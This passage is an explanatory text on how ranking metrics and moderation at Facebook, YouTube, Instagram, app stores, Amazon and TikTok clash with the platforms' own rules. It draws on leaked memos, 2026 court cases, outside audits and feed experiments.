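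The company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017, a motive it publicized less. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe internal memos and training videos that gave both motives. One employee argued in a video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them, so the two motives may have seemed compatible.

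Facebook measured success with a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and ranked the feed to maximize it. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction (such as "love" or "angry") or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment was worth 30. CNN Business reports that a comment could qualify with as few as five different words or symbols, and that Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people interacting were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

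Here is how the pill video might compare with the soup recipe, using invented numbers and counting interactions between friends in full:

| Post | Likes | Reactions | Significant comments | MSI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup recipe | 200 | 10 | 3 | 200 + 50 + 90 = 340 |
| Diabetes pill | 40 | 30, all angry | 25 | 40 + 150 + 750 = 940 |

The video gets almost three times as many points as the recipe, although far fewer people like it and most of its comments may come from people telling the seller to stop lying. If those people were strangers to the seller, the discount would cut the video's total to 282, below the recipe's. The discount was therefore an important safeguard, but it couldn't help when friends and relatives quarreled.

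The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, people found posts shared by close connections more trustworthy and more meaningful. But many users said in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and political parties also complained. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care were not spreading well. In April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative, and that the team blamed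 the new ranking. Both had reasons of their own to blame Facebook, since BuzzFeed lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and a party may prefer to blame software for its attacks on opponents. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own data, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

The weight of the angry reaction later attracted the most publicity. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, staff proposed cutting the value of emoji reactions in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment, then cut each reaction to 1.5 likes in 2020. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero that September. Its data scientists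 found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before, so Facebook could probably have made this change earlier without losing much activity. In our example, though, the pill video would still score 790, because nearly all of its remaining points come from comments.

Most of this material broke no rule. Facebook permits angry political posts, and in 2018 it usually demoted false news without removing it. It did prohibit incitement to violence and some health misinformation, so part of what the formula promoted contradicted stated policy, but the published documents don't establish how much. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization, and that Facebook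 had an integrity team to find and limit such problems.

### The downstream fix

Part of the new ranking system, called "downstream MSI", predicted how much people would comment on and share a post as it passed from one user to the next. A false cure could therefore rank highly in someone's feed because the system predicted that strangers further along the chain would comment on it or share it. The integrity team found a way to limit this effect.

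Early tests showed that reducing the role of this prediction for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend it to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't think the company could "go broad", and added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

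This condition made MSI a guardrail metric. Zuckerberg knew what the fix was for when he set the condition, so the decision looks much more like a deliberate trade-off than an accident or a failure of communication between teams. The memo doesn't show how much the wider change would have reduced engagement, or how large a drop Zuckerberg would have accepted.

Facebook could reasonably defend the decision because it had already acted on politics and health, where false posts probably do the most damage, and in a few countries at risk of violence, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. Long chains of reshares can also spread useful posts, such as appeals to find a missing child. But the partial fix worked only on posts that Facebook's software recognized as civic or health-related. The civic classifier missed many civic posts in countries at risk of conflict, as staff knew, so some of the places where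 false rumors were most dangerous got the least protection.

In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, Facebook staff tried to get around this weakness. They proposed a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with three test groups and a comparison group. The first group's feed would stop using downstream predictions of shares to rank any kind of post. The second's would slow posts that were spreading quickly from person to person, and the third's would demote posts that had already been reshared at least twice. None of these methods depends on identifying what a post is about, so they also work in languages for which Facebook has poor classifiers. Staff planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and the number of visits.

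In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's memo, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the company now thought the disadvantages of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects like politics.

### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube had changed its own proxy in 2012, when it began ranking videos mainly by how long people watched them, because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles. It also set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time, and reached it that October. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who led the effort, describes it in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018).

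Despite the goal, YouTube went ahead with its demotion of tabloid-style videos, even though this reduced viewing. Other proposals had less success. Mark Bergen interviewed more than 20 current and former staff for *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (Bloomberg, 2019). One of them, the former Google engineer Yonatan Zunger, said YouTube turned down his proposal to keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. Another employee grouped far-right videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement rivaled that of music, sports and games. It is unclear who saw the analysis, and a person familiar with the executive team told Bloomberg that they didn't recall it.

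YouTube disputes that it profits from extremism. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the New York Times in March 2019 that extreme videos do not attract more engagement or watch time than other videos. That is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2018 claim that engagement rises as content nears the policy line, but the two companies may have measured different things, and neither published its data.

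In January 2019, YouTube adopted something close to Zunger's proposal. It announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were flat-earth claims, blatant falsehoods about the September 11 attacks and phony miracle cures for serious illnesses. People could still find these videos through search or subscribe to the channels that made them. Human evaluators rated sample videos using published guidelines, and YouTube trained software on their ratings. The company estimated that the change would affect less than 1 percent of its videos.

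That December, YouTube reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time, on average, watching this material through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. The number covers only one route to the videos. If half of all borderline viewing had come that way, for example, and the rest stayed the same, total borderline viewing would have fallen by 35 percent. YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline, so outsiders couldn't check the result from its announcement. Still, a drop this large suggests that the earlier exposure had depended on ranking choices that YouTube could change.

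Recommending borderline videos did not contradict any stated policy, but YouTube's rules change. In 2023 it announced that it would remove videos promoting harmful or ineffective cancer treatments, which prohibited some of the miracle-cure videos that had been unwelcome but allowed. In June 2025 the New York Times reported that YouTube had also loosened its rules in practice, by telling moderators to leave up videos they considered in the public interest if no more than half of the content, up from a quarter, broke the rules.

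For videos that do break its rules, YouTube publishes the violative view rate, an estimate of the share of views they receive. In the last quarter of 2020, they received 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views, down from 63 to 72 three years earlier. The later rate still amounts to about 1.7 million views in every billion. The estimate doesn't show how much of the decline came from faster removal and how much from better ranking.

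### Instagram's suggested accounts

Instagram recommends accounts to follow as well as posts, and because it personalizes these recommendations, it can lead an adult who looks for children's accounts to more of them. Meta forbids all sexual exploitation of children, so the contradiction between ranking and policy is much clearer in Instagram's history than in that of Facebook's feed or YouTube.

In May 2025, lawyers for the US Federal Trade Commission showed a court an internal presentation from 2019. Bloomberg reported that children made up 27 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to adults it suspected of grooming, compared with 7 percent of those it recommended to adults in general. Lee's 64 percent figure has no such comparison. Children's share of recommendations was almost four times as high for the suspected groomers, probably because the software had learned from their behavior.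 A child's account breaks no rule, so checking only the recommended account would not have helped, and Instagram also had to consider who was receiving the recommendation.

Instagram could have protected many children by making their accounts private, so that strangers couldn't see their posts without permission. According to a brief by people and school districts suing Meta, which TIME covered in November 2025, company researchers recommended in 2019 that Instagram do this by default for all teenagers. The next year, growth staff estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it did so. Meta made new accounts private by default for under-16s in 2021 and extended the setting to all teenagers in 2024. The brief also cites a 2022 audit that found Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in one day.

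If the brief is accurate, a growth metric helped delay a safety measure that several departments supported. But lawyers wrote the brief to win a case, and Stone said it relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Meta also points to other protections, such as restricting messages from adults to teenagers who don't follow them.

Instagram's recommendations also helped offenders find one another. In June 2023 Jeff Horwitz and Katherine Blunt reported in the Wall Street Journal, with help from university researchers, that they connected people with networks of accounts that advertised child abuse material. Meta had failed to remove accounts that plainly broke its rules, and its software was also promoting them. Meta acknowledged problems with its enforcement, set up a task force, and said it had taken down 27 such networks in the previous two years.

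### The 2026 trials

Four major cases over engagement and child safety or over Meta's public promises reached a verdict or a settlement in 2026.

| Case | Outcome | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta, on child safety | $942 million and ordered changes to the platforms | Meta said it would appeal |
| New Mexico v. Meta, on privacy and content moderation | $25 billion | Meta signaled an appeal; the judge had yet to rule on an outside monitor |
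| A young woman v. Meta and Google, in Los Angeles | $6 million | Both companies appealed in July |
| States v. Meta, in federal court in Oakland | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion | Individuals and school districts can continue their own cases |

The first New Mexico case is the most relevant to Instagram's recommendations. In March, jurors set a penalty of $375 million after deciding that Meta had knowingly damaged the mental health of children and had hidden information about their sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered Meta to reduce addictive features, verify ages better and improve how it handles reports of child sexual abuse, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The total of $942 million is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was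 about $60 billion. Meta replied that it had been open about the difficulty of finding and removing "bad actors and harmful content", and that the claims misrepresented the facts.

In New Mexico's other case, which was about Meta's public promises, a jury found in September that the company had willfully lied on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the statements were about hate speech and misinformation, but much of the case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles. In October, Judge Francis Mathew found that Facebook had kept making promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

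The $25 billion penalty is based on the number of violations, not on an estimate of the harm. On some counts, jurors treated each statement as having deceived all 2.1 million people in the state, including those who didn't use Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). This produced almost 44 million violations. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219 billion, but Mathew reduced the amount to about $570 per violation. Meta argues that the state never proved that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. An appeals court could reduce the number of violations, and so the penalty, even if it agreed that Meta had lied.

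The Los Angeles verdict has less to do with prohibited material. Jurors held Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A feed can be hard to stop watching even if none of its posts break the rules. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and the companies appealed separately (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

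Meta's stated policy bars children under 13 from its platforms, but in the Oakland case the states accused it of collecting such children's data anyway (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Some of these children get in by giving a false birth date, so the dispute was partly about how hard Meta had tried to detect them. On the trial's second day, former Meta safety leader Arturo Béjar testified that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first while publicly praising the company's efforts, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. The jury never ruled on that testimony, because Meta settled with 52 attorneys general a week later without admitting wrongdoing.

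Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $5 billion of the settlement depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed, hide the number of likes from them by default and limit their use at night. Critics object that the settlement allows infinite scrolling and leaves the personalized feed as the default. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and Meta must correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the audits but noted that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

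## Tests from outside: ads, app stores, marketplaces and recommendations

Journalists and researchers rarely see a platform's internal documents or auditors' reports, so they usually have to test from outside whether it follows its own rules. They run searches, set up test accounts, look through public ad archives, or submit material that breaks a rule and see what happens. These tests can reveal a contradiction without a leak or a lawsuit, but they seldom establish its cause.

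### The same image as an ad and as a post

Meta forbids pornography in both ads and ordinary posts. *Pay-to-Play* (2025), an investigation by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found more than 3,000 pornographic ads that Meta had approved and distributed over the previous year. Meta showed them more than 8 million times in the European Union. The ads promoted things such as sexual enhancement products and hook-up sites, and many used AI-generated images, video or audio. When the researchers uploaded the same images from ordinary accounts, Meta removed the images.

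The 3,000 ads alone wouldn't tell us much about the cause, since any filter misses some violations. The second step is more informative because it is a paired test, which keeps the item the same and changes something else, in this case whether it ran as an ad or a post. If Meta's software couldn't recognize the images as pornography, the posts should have stayed up too.

AI Forensics concluded that Meta has the technology to detect pornography but exempts paying advertisers from the rules. The result is also compatible with several other explanations, and further tests could help distinguish between them.

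| Possible explanation | Further test |
|---|---|
| Meta knowingly spares advertisers | Compare advertisers who spend a lot with those who spend little |
| Separate systems check ads and posts, and nobody has connected them | See whether removing the post leads Meta to remove the ad |
| Ads have a higher enforcement threshold | Submit images ranging from mild to explicit, and note where removals begin on each surface |
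| The accounts that posted the images looked suspicious | Post the images from long-established accounts |
| Meta had already removed the ads, and its software matched the posts to them | Use new images, and post them before submitting the ads |

Another problem is that the researchers started with ads that had already passed review, so their results could look like a double standard even if the same filter treated ads and posts identically. Suppose that filter catches 90 percent of pornographic images and misses the rest at random. If advertisers submit 30,000 pornographic ads, 3,000 get through. When researchers post the images from those ads, the filter catches 2,700.

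Real filters are less random than that. A model will normally give identical files the same score, so chance probably explains only a small part of the result. But an ad and a post may differ in cropping, caption or reviewer. A better test would submit each of a set of new images as both an ad and a post. It would also be harder to run ethically, because the researchers would have to withdraw any approved ad before strangers saw it.

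Meta protected large Chinese agencies' flagged ads, which somewhat supports the first explanation, but those agencies may have had no connection to the ads that AI Forensics found.

### A reporter's banned investment ads

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters created ads that asked people whether they wanted to earn 10 percent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 percent a year. Meta forbids promotions for get-rich-quick schemes. Horwitz bought the ads through agencies that had access to accounts from Meta's Chinese partners, and told the agencies that the ads would break the rules. They agreed to run them for a slightly higher commission. Horwitz describes the test in an article hosted by the Pulitzer Prizes.

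The first ads went live within 20 minutes. They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. After four days, they had drawn well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told the people who wrote in that the offer was too good to be true.

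In an early trial without such an agency, Meta's systems had immediately shut down a flagged ad. The test is therefore roughly comparable to the AI Forensics study, except that it varied the account rather than where the content appeared. It suggests that the type of account affected enforcement, as one would expect from the internal documents. But Horwitz ran only a few ads, on a planned budget of about $300, and did not assign them to accounts at random. Lawyers had also cleared the wording, which was a question with no explicit promise, so the ads may have been harder to recognize than a typical scam.

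Meta's Advantage+ feature then generated ten variants of the ads with new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities. It also suggested new text, some of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta recommended that Horwitz authorize all the variants so that its software could test them and spend the money on the most successful ones. Horwitz declined because Reuters does not allow its reporters to make false statements.

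The optimizer had turned a dubious question into a false promise, similar to what the investors in *Bouck* alleged. The variants never ran, so we don't know whether Meta's review would have stopped them. Perhaps the tool just adds phrases that have worked in other ads, and nobody built it to check whether a product exists.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that company policy bars its Chinese partners from working with foreign agencies. Meta deleted its public directory of partner agencies and began reviewing the program. These steps may close one route for such ads, but they don't explain why the ads passed Meta's review.

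### Counting ads for nudify services

It takes more than one test to show whether a company is improving. The publication Indicator has repeatedly searched Meta's Ad Library for ads for nudify services, which Meta prohibits. In June 2025, Meta announced new technology to detect these ads. Indicator counted more than 25,000 of them in all of 2025, and its later audit still found at least 11,336 between February 2026 and the summer or autumn of that year. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of the ads in the later audit and took no action against the other 1,616.

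The removal rate is less impressive than it sounds, because late removals prevent few views, as in Nextdoor's first trial. If every ad was due to get 1,000 views, and Meta removed 85.7 percent of the ads after 800 views each, it would prevent only about 17 percent of the views. Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, argued that Meta keeps the revenue from the time an ad was running and could use its technology to stop such ads before they start.

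Meta said it would review the ads and told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation. There is evidence of such tactics in another audit, where Indicator found that while Meta was blocking ads for one website, the site's operator had already run 330 more through other pages and accounts. But in the audit Meta was responding to, at least 5,909 of the 11,336 ads, or 52 percent, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already documented and shared with Meta. A new disguise might explain why software missed an ad, but checking a website's address against a list of known offenders is much easier than recognizing a disguised ad.

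The most serious case involves child sexual abuse imagery. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (September 2026) identified 332 ads that had passed Meta's review that year and contained such imagery, most of it altered with AI. Meta had removed 183 of them by September 1. It removed the other 149 within hours of receiving the group's findings, which suggests that its staff could easily recognize the violations once they looked.

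Meta also corrected its records. The public notices for 113 of the ads it had already removed had cited a rule on adult content or a general advertising rule, without mentioning children. Statistics compiled from those notices would have counted only 70 of the 183 removed ads as child exploitation. Meta did not answer the group's questions about how it classifies such violations. It had earlier told Wired that many of the first 53 ads the group found predated a new AI detection system, but the group says it then identified hundreds more that ran later.

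These ads reached about 36,000 people in the EU and the UK, or a little over 100 per ad. Nearly 80 percent of them also ran in the United States, where Meta doesn't publish the reach of such ads. Meta's Ad Library keeps ads from the EU and the UK for a year. In the United States, it drops most non-political ads as soon as they stop running, so researchers who look later will miss most of them.

### App stores and search suggestions

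For the investigation mentioned at the beginning, the Tech Transparency Project tested the Apple and Google app stores using new accounts. Its researchers entered seven search terms, including "nudify", "undress" and "face swap", and recorded what each store suggested after every keystroke. They then downloaded the top ten apps for each term, including sponsored ones, and tried them on AI-generated photographs of women who don't exist.

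| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Different apps in the top ten results | 46 | 49 |
| Apps that could undress women | 18 (39%) | 20 (41%) |
| Such apps found through suggested searches | 9 | 2 |
| Apps removed after the investigation | 15 | 7 |

Two of the Google searches also displayed a scrolling row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic.

Google said it had suspended many of the apps and was still taking action. Apple declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project but gave some details to the technology site 9to5Mac, which published them in *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users to* (2026). Apple had removed 15 of the 28 apps, told the developers of six others to fix problems within 14 days, and found no violation in the remaining seven. It also said it had blocked many of the search terms before it saw the findings and had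 since blocked more. Neither company explained to the group why its search function had led to the apps.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The group's count includes apps that could show a woman nude or scantily clad. One developer said Google had investigated its app after an earlier report and found it fully compliant. In some tests of face-swap apps, the researchers supplied the nude picture themselves, so the app was a general tool that lacked a safeguard, not one designed to undress people. The group also reports that the apps it found had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue. Those totals cover all uses of the apps, including harmless face swaps, so they don't measure demand for fake nudes.

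The choice of search terms matters too. Someone who types "undress" into an app store probably wants such an app, and a search engine built for relevance is designed to return one. The main failure in that case is that the store approved the app. Ads and suggested searches are better evidence of promotion. For example, Apple's software suggested "image to video ai nsfw" to a tester who had typed only "AI NS".

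Testers can avoid choosing search terms by letting the platform suggest them. In 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tried this on TikTok with a handful of accounts registered as 13-year-olds, all with the app's restricted mode switched on. TikTok suggested sexualized searches that led to pornography, in some cases as soon as the tester opened the search bar. TikTok's rules forbid such material. The company said it had removed the violating content and improved its search suggestions. The test used too few accounts to measure how often real teenagers get such suggestions, but the testers hadn't expressed any interest that could have prompted them.

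Public pressure seems to have changed the app stores. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project reported more than 100 nudify apps across the two stores, and each company removed more than two dozen. The April searches still found many. By September, Google said it had suspended hundreds of apps and restricted related search terms such as "nudify". Restricting a term helps people who would have searched for it, but repeating the April test with the same words may now undercount the nudify apps that remain in the store.

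### Vaccine misinformation on Amazon

Some of the best-designed outside tests are now several years old. Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, ran 48 vaccine-related searches on Amazon every day for 15 days. They sorted each search five ways and kept the top ten results from each. The 36,000 results contained 3,180 different products, which they labeled by hand. About 10.5 percent promoted health misinformation and 9 percent debunked it.

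These percentages treat a book that appeared once the same as one that appeared every day at the top of the page. To take account of ranking, Juneja and Mitra gave each product a score of 1 if it promoted misinformation, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it debunked misinformation. They then calculated three measures for each page of results:

input bias = average score of all the results

output bias = average score, with more weight on higher-ranked results

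rank bias = output bias − input bias

The output bias is the mean of the average scores for the top result, the top two, the top three and so on. If a page lists two products that promote misinformation, followed by two that debunk it, the input bias is 0. The running averages are 1, 1, 0.33 and 0, so the output bias and the rank bias are both 0.58. If the debunking products came first, both would be −0.58.

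With Amazon's default sorting, the results for most topics leaned towards misinformation. Sorting by customer reviews made this worse, apparently because the misleading products had high ratings, while sorting by newest arrivals favored products that debunked misinformation. The search term "vaccine" had an output bias of 0.99 under one sorting option, meaning almost every result promoted misinformation.

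Amazon's recommendations were more one-sided. Of the different products it recommended alongside the top search results, 13 percent promoted misinformation and 2 percent debunked it. The average score rises to 0.42 when every appearance of each product is counted, so at least 42 percent of the recommendations shown must have promoted misinformation. Some of the searches were for things like anti-vaccine books, so a typical shopper would have seen far less. Ninety-eight of the misleading products appeared in sponsored recommendations.

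Juneja and Mitra also created accounts and built up a history on each over a week. When an account clicked on misleading products, every recommended product they checked on its homepage promoted misinformation by the fourth day. Adding such products to the shopping cart had a weaker effect than clicking on them. They used only two accounts for each combination of action and product type, so the exact pattern may not be reliable.

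Juneja and Mitra measured random variation by giving each control account an identical twin that behaved the same way. Under the default sorting, the twins' search results seldom matched, so Juneja and Mitra couldn't tell whether a difference between two other accounts came from personalization or chance, and they drew no conclusion about it. Many simpler tests have no twin accounts, so researchers could easily mistake such differences for personalization.

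Most of these misleading products broke no Amazon rule. Nearly two-thirds were books, which Amazon allowed. The clearest contradictions were dietary supplements that sellers claimed could cure diseases, a claim Amazon's policy prohibited. Health and personal care products, which include supplements, made up about a tenth of the misleading products, or about 1 percent of all the products in the study.

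Amazon changed its treatment of the books a few months after the audit. *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the Republican-led staff of the House Judiciary Committee, quotes internal emails from March 2021. White House officials had searched Amazon for "vaccines" and sent the company screenshots of the results. A week later, Amazon had assigned a "Do Not Promote" label for anti-vaccine books to 43 products. One employee wrote that the impetus was criticism from the Biden administration about "sensitive books we're giving prominent placement to".

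In its report, the committee calls this government censorship, but Amazon's vice president of public policy testified that the company had already been considering the policy for about a month. Amazon could stop promoting books while keeping them on sale, and it could introduce the change within days because it already had a similar label for extremist material. The emails don't show how well the new label worked or whether Amazon still uses it.

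### Regretted videos and ads on false articles

Test accounts behave artificially, so Mozilla (2021) recruited real YouTube users. It reported that YouTube was recommending videos that often violated the site's own policies. According to the full study, *YouTube Regrets*, 37,380 people installed a browser extension for reporting videos they wished they hadn't watched, and 1,662 of them submitted 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021. Research assistants from the University of Exeter helped Mozilla compare the videos with YouTube's published guidelines. Misinformation, especially about COVID-19, was the most common problem among the videos they judged unfit for YouTube or its recommendations.

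The Daily Dot noted that 71 percent of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. But YouTube's Neal Mohan had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70 percent of the time people spent on the site, so we would expect about 71 percent of regretted videos to be recommended ones even if recommendations were no worse than anything else. Monica Lee's figure for extremist groups on Facebook has the same weakness. Mozilla's comparison with searches is more useful. It found that recommended videos were 40 percent more likely to be reported than videos the volunteers had searched for, though people may be more likely to regret something they didn't choose.

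The volunteers had signed up for a project about regrettable videos, so they may not resemble other users, and only about 4 percent of them reported anything. YouTube replied that recommended borderline videos made up well under 1 percent of viewing. The two sides' numbers don't conflict. At YouTube's violative view rate for late 2020, someone who watched 20 videos a day would have seen about one prohibited video a month. If all 37,380 volunteers had watched that much throughout the study, their views of prohibited videos would have totaled hundreds of thousands.

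In October 2022, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined the ads that Google places on outside websites, sharing the revenue with their owners. Google's rules bar ads from pages that make certain harmful false claims, for example about health. ProPublica found Google ads on about two-fifths of roughly 800 articles about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had already rated false. It also found that Google's enforcement was weaker in languages other than English. Google pointed to the very large number of pages from which it had removed ads.

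ProPublica's design is more informative than a simple count of bad examples because it shows what share of the articles it checked carried Google ads. But fact-checkers tend to choose popular articles, and not every article they rate false breaks Google's advertising rules. The two-fifths figure is therefore not the share of all misinformation that carries Google ads, or Google's error rate.

### Search terms, test accounts and missing totals

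Researchers' choices can change the result of a test as much as the platform's software does. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) used 30 TikTok accounts to search for information about breast cancer. Of the 7,199 results relevant to cancer, 21.8 percent contained possible misinformation. Searches about alternative medicine kept returning misinformation well below the top results. A study that used only such terms might report a much higher share for "cancer searches on TikTok", even if both studies measured their own results correctly.

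Test accounts raise a similar problem. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns by trial and error how to get as much of a chosen subject as possible from TikTok's feed. After each video, the software receives a reward based on how close the video is to the target, and uses it to adjust which videos it likes or skips. TikTok showed it twice as much negative mental health content as it showed a comparison account. This approach can help find the worst that a recommender will do, but few people try so persistently to get videos on one subject.

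In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave their accounts more varied interests and got a very different result. They first had each of 32 accounts watch and like 25 videos on one of four contested topics. For the next 15 days, the accounts scrolled for up to an hour a day and liked videos about their topic and any cooking videos that came up. The table gives the total number of videos on each topic received by the eight accounts assigned to it.

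| Topic | Videos on that topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Outside politics, cooking videos gradually came to dominate the feeds. Accounts that had started with anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two videos about vaccines over the whole period. This suggests that TikTok's software doesn't always push people further into whatever they have watched. Popularity doesn't fully explain the result, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics were about equally popular. TikTok may be deliberately limiting subjects that attract misinformation.

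Pecher and colleagues used only new accounts that appeared to be in the United States, with cooking as the only neutral interest. They also didn't check whether any of the videos broke TikTok's rules. Their result is consistent with the personalization loops that Jamie and colleagues found for mental health videos, but it shows that such loops depend on the topic and on what else a person likes.

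Most outside tests also have no total to compare their findings with. The pornographic ads that AI Forensics found received 8 million views in a year, or about 22,000 a day across the EU. If Meta showed people there a billion ads a day (an invented figure), that would be about one view in 45,000. Whether that is a good record depends on how much harm the ads do and how hard they were to catch. Without the total, a reader can't tell whether Meta is doing better or worse than a rival whose ads nobody has searched.

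Outside researchers nearly always undercount, because they find only what their searches reach. They found thousands of prohibited ads, while Meta's own staff estimated that users saw billions of scam ads a day. A count can rise because the problem has grown or because the researchers have become better at finding it, and it can fall because the company has learned which words the researchers search for, as Meta did in Japan. Tracking what a panel of ordinary people sees, as the Facebook study of 132 users did, avoids some of these problems but is slow and raises privacy concerns.

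### Repeating TikTok audits

A test is more convincing if someone else can repeat it. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier studies of how TikTok personalizes its feed, more than three years after the main one. This took them about nine person-months. One team had published code with essential parts missing, and the link to another team's code no longer worked. The published descriptions left out details such as how long an account should watch each video.

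TikTok had also changed. About a quarter of the items in the feed were now ads, and one in 20 was a livestream, so the old software would not have worked. Some of the original accounts had followed a sports event that was long over. TikTok banned five of the new test accounts towards the end of the study and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned test accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. Platforms have good reasons to ban automated accounts, which can spread propaganda, but the bans also make honest tests harder.

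In the earlier studies, following a creator had the strongest effect on what TikTok showed next, but in the new one, watching a video for longer did. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were about 35 percent similar in the main earlier study and only about 10 percent similar in the new one. When feeds vary this much, one test account could easily differ from one control account by chance.

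How researchers analyze their data can also change the answer. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags on videos shown to accounts in different countries. Location had a very large effect under a strict measure of similarity, but a much smaller one under a looser measure that counted two videos as similar if they shared a single hashtag.

The team later used their rights under European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on the test accounts. The viewing history was almost complete, but most accounts had no record of the likes and follows that the software had made through TikTok's website. Follows that non-automated accounts made on the website were also missing, while those made in the mobile app appeared. Some experiments that seemed to measure how TikTok responds to a like may therefore have relied on likes that TikTok never registered.

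## Field experiments: what changing the ranking does

Audits like these cannot easily separate the effect of a platform's ranking from chance and users' own choices. Field experiments avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning real users to different feeds, as platforms do in their own A/B tests.

Researchers have used field experiments to test whether ranking by engagement exposes people to more harmful material, and whether showing them less of it reduces engagement, as some economic models assume. Nearly all of the experiments measure toxic, hostile or unreliable content, and platforms allow most of it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a ranker could promote prohibited material than of how often it does.

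### Engagement-ranked and chronological feeds

In February 2023, Twitter users could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets each person would have seen in each feed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

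The engagement-ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological tweets, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average engagement-ranked tweet was angrier than about 68 percent of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

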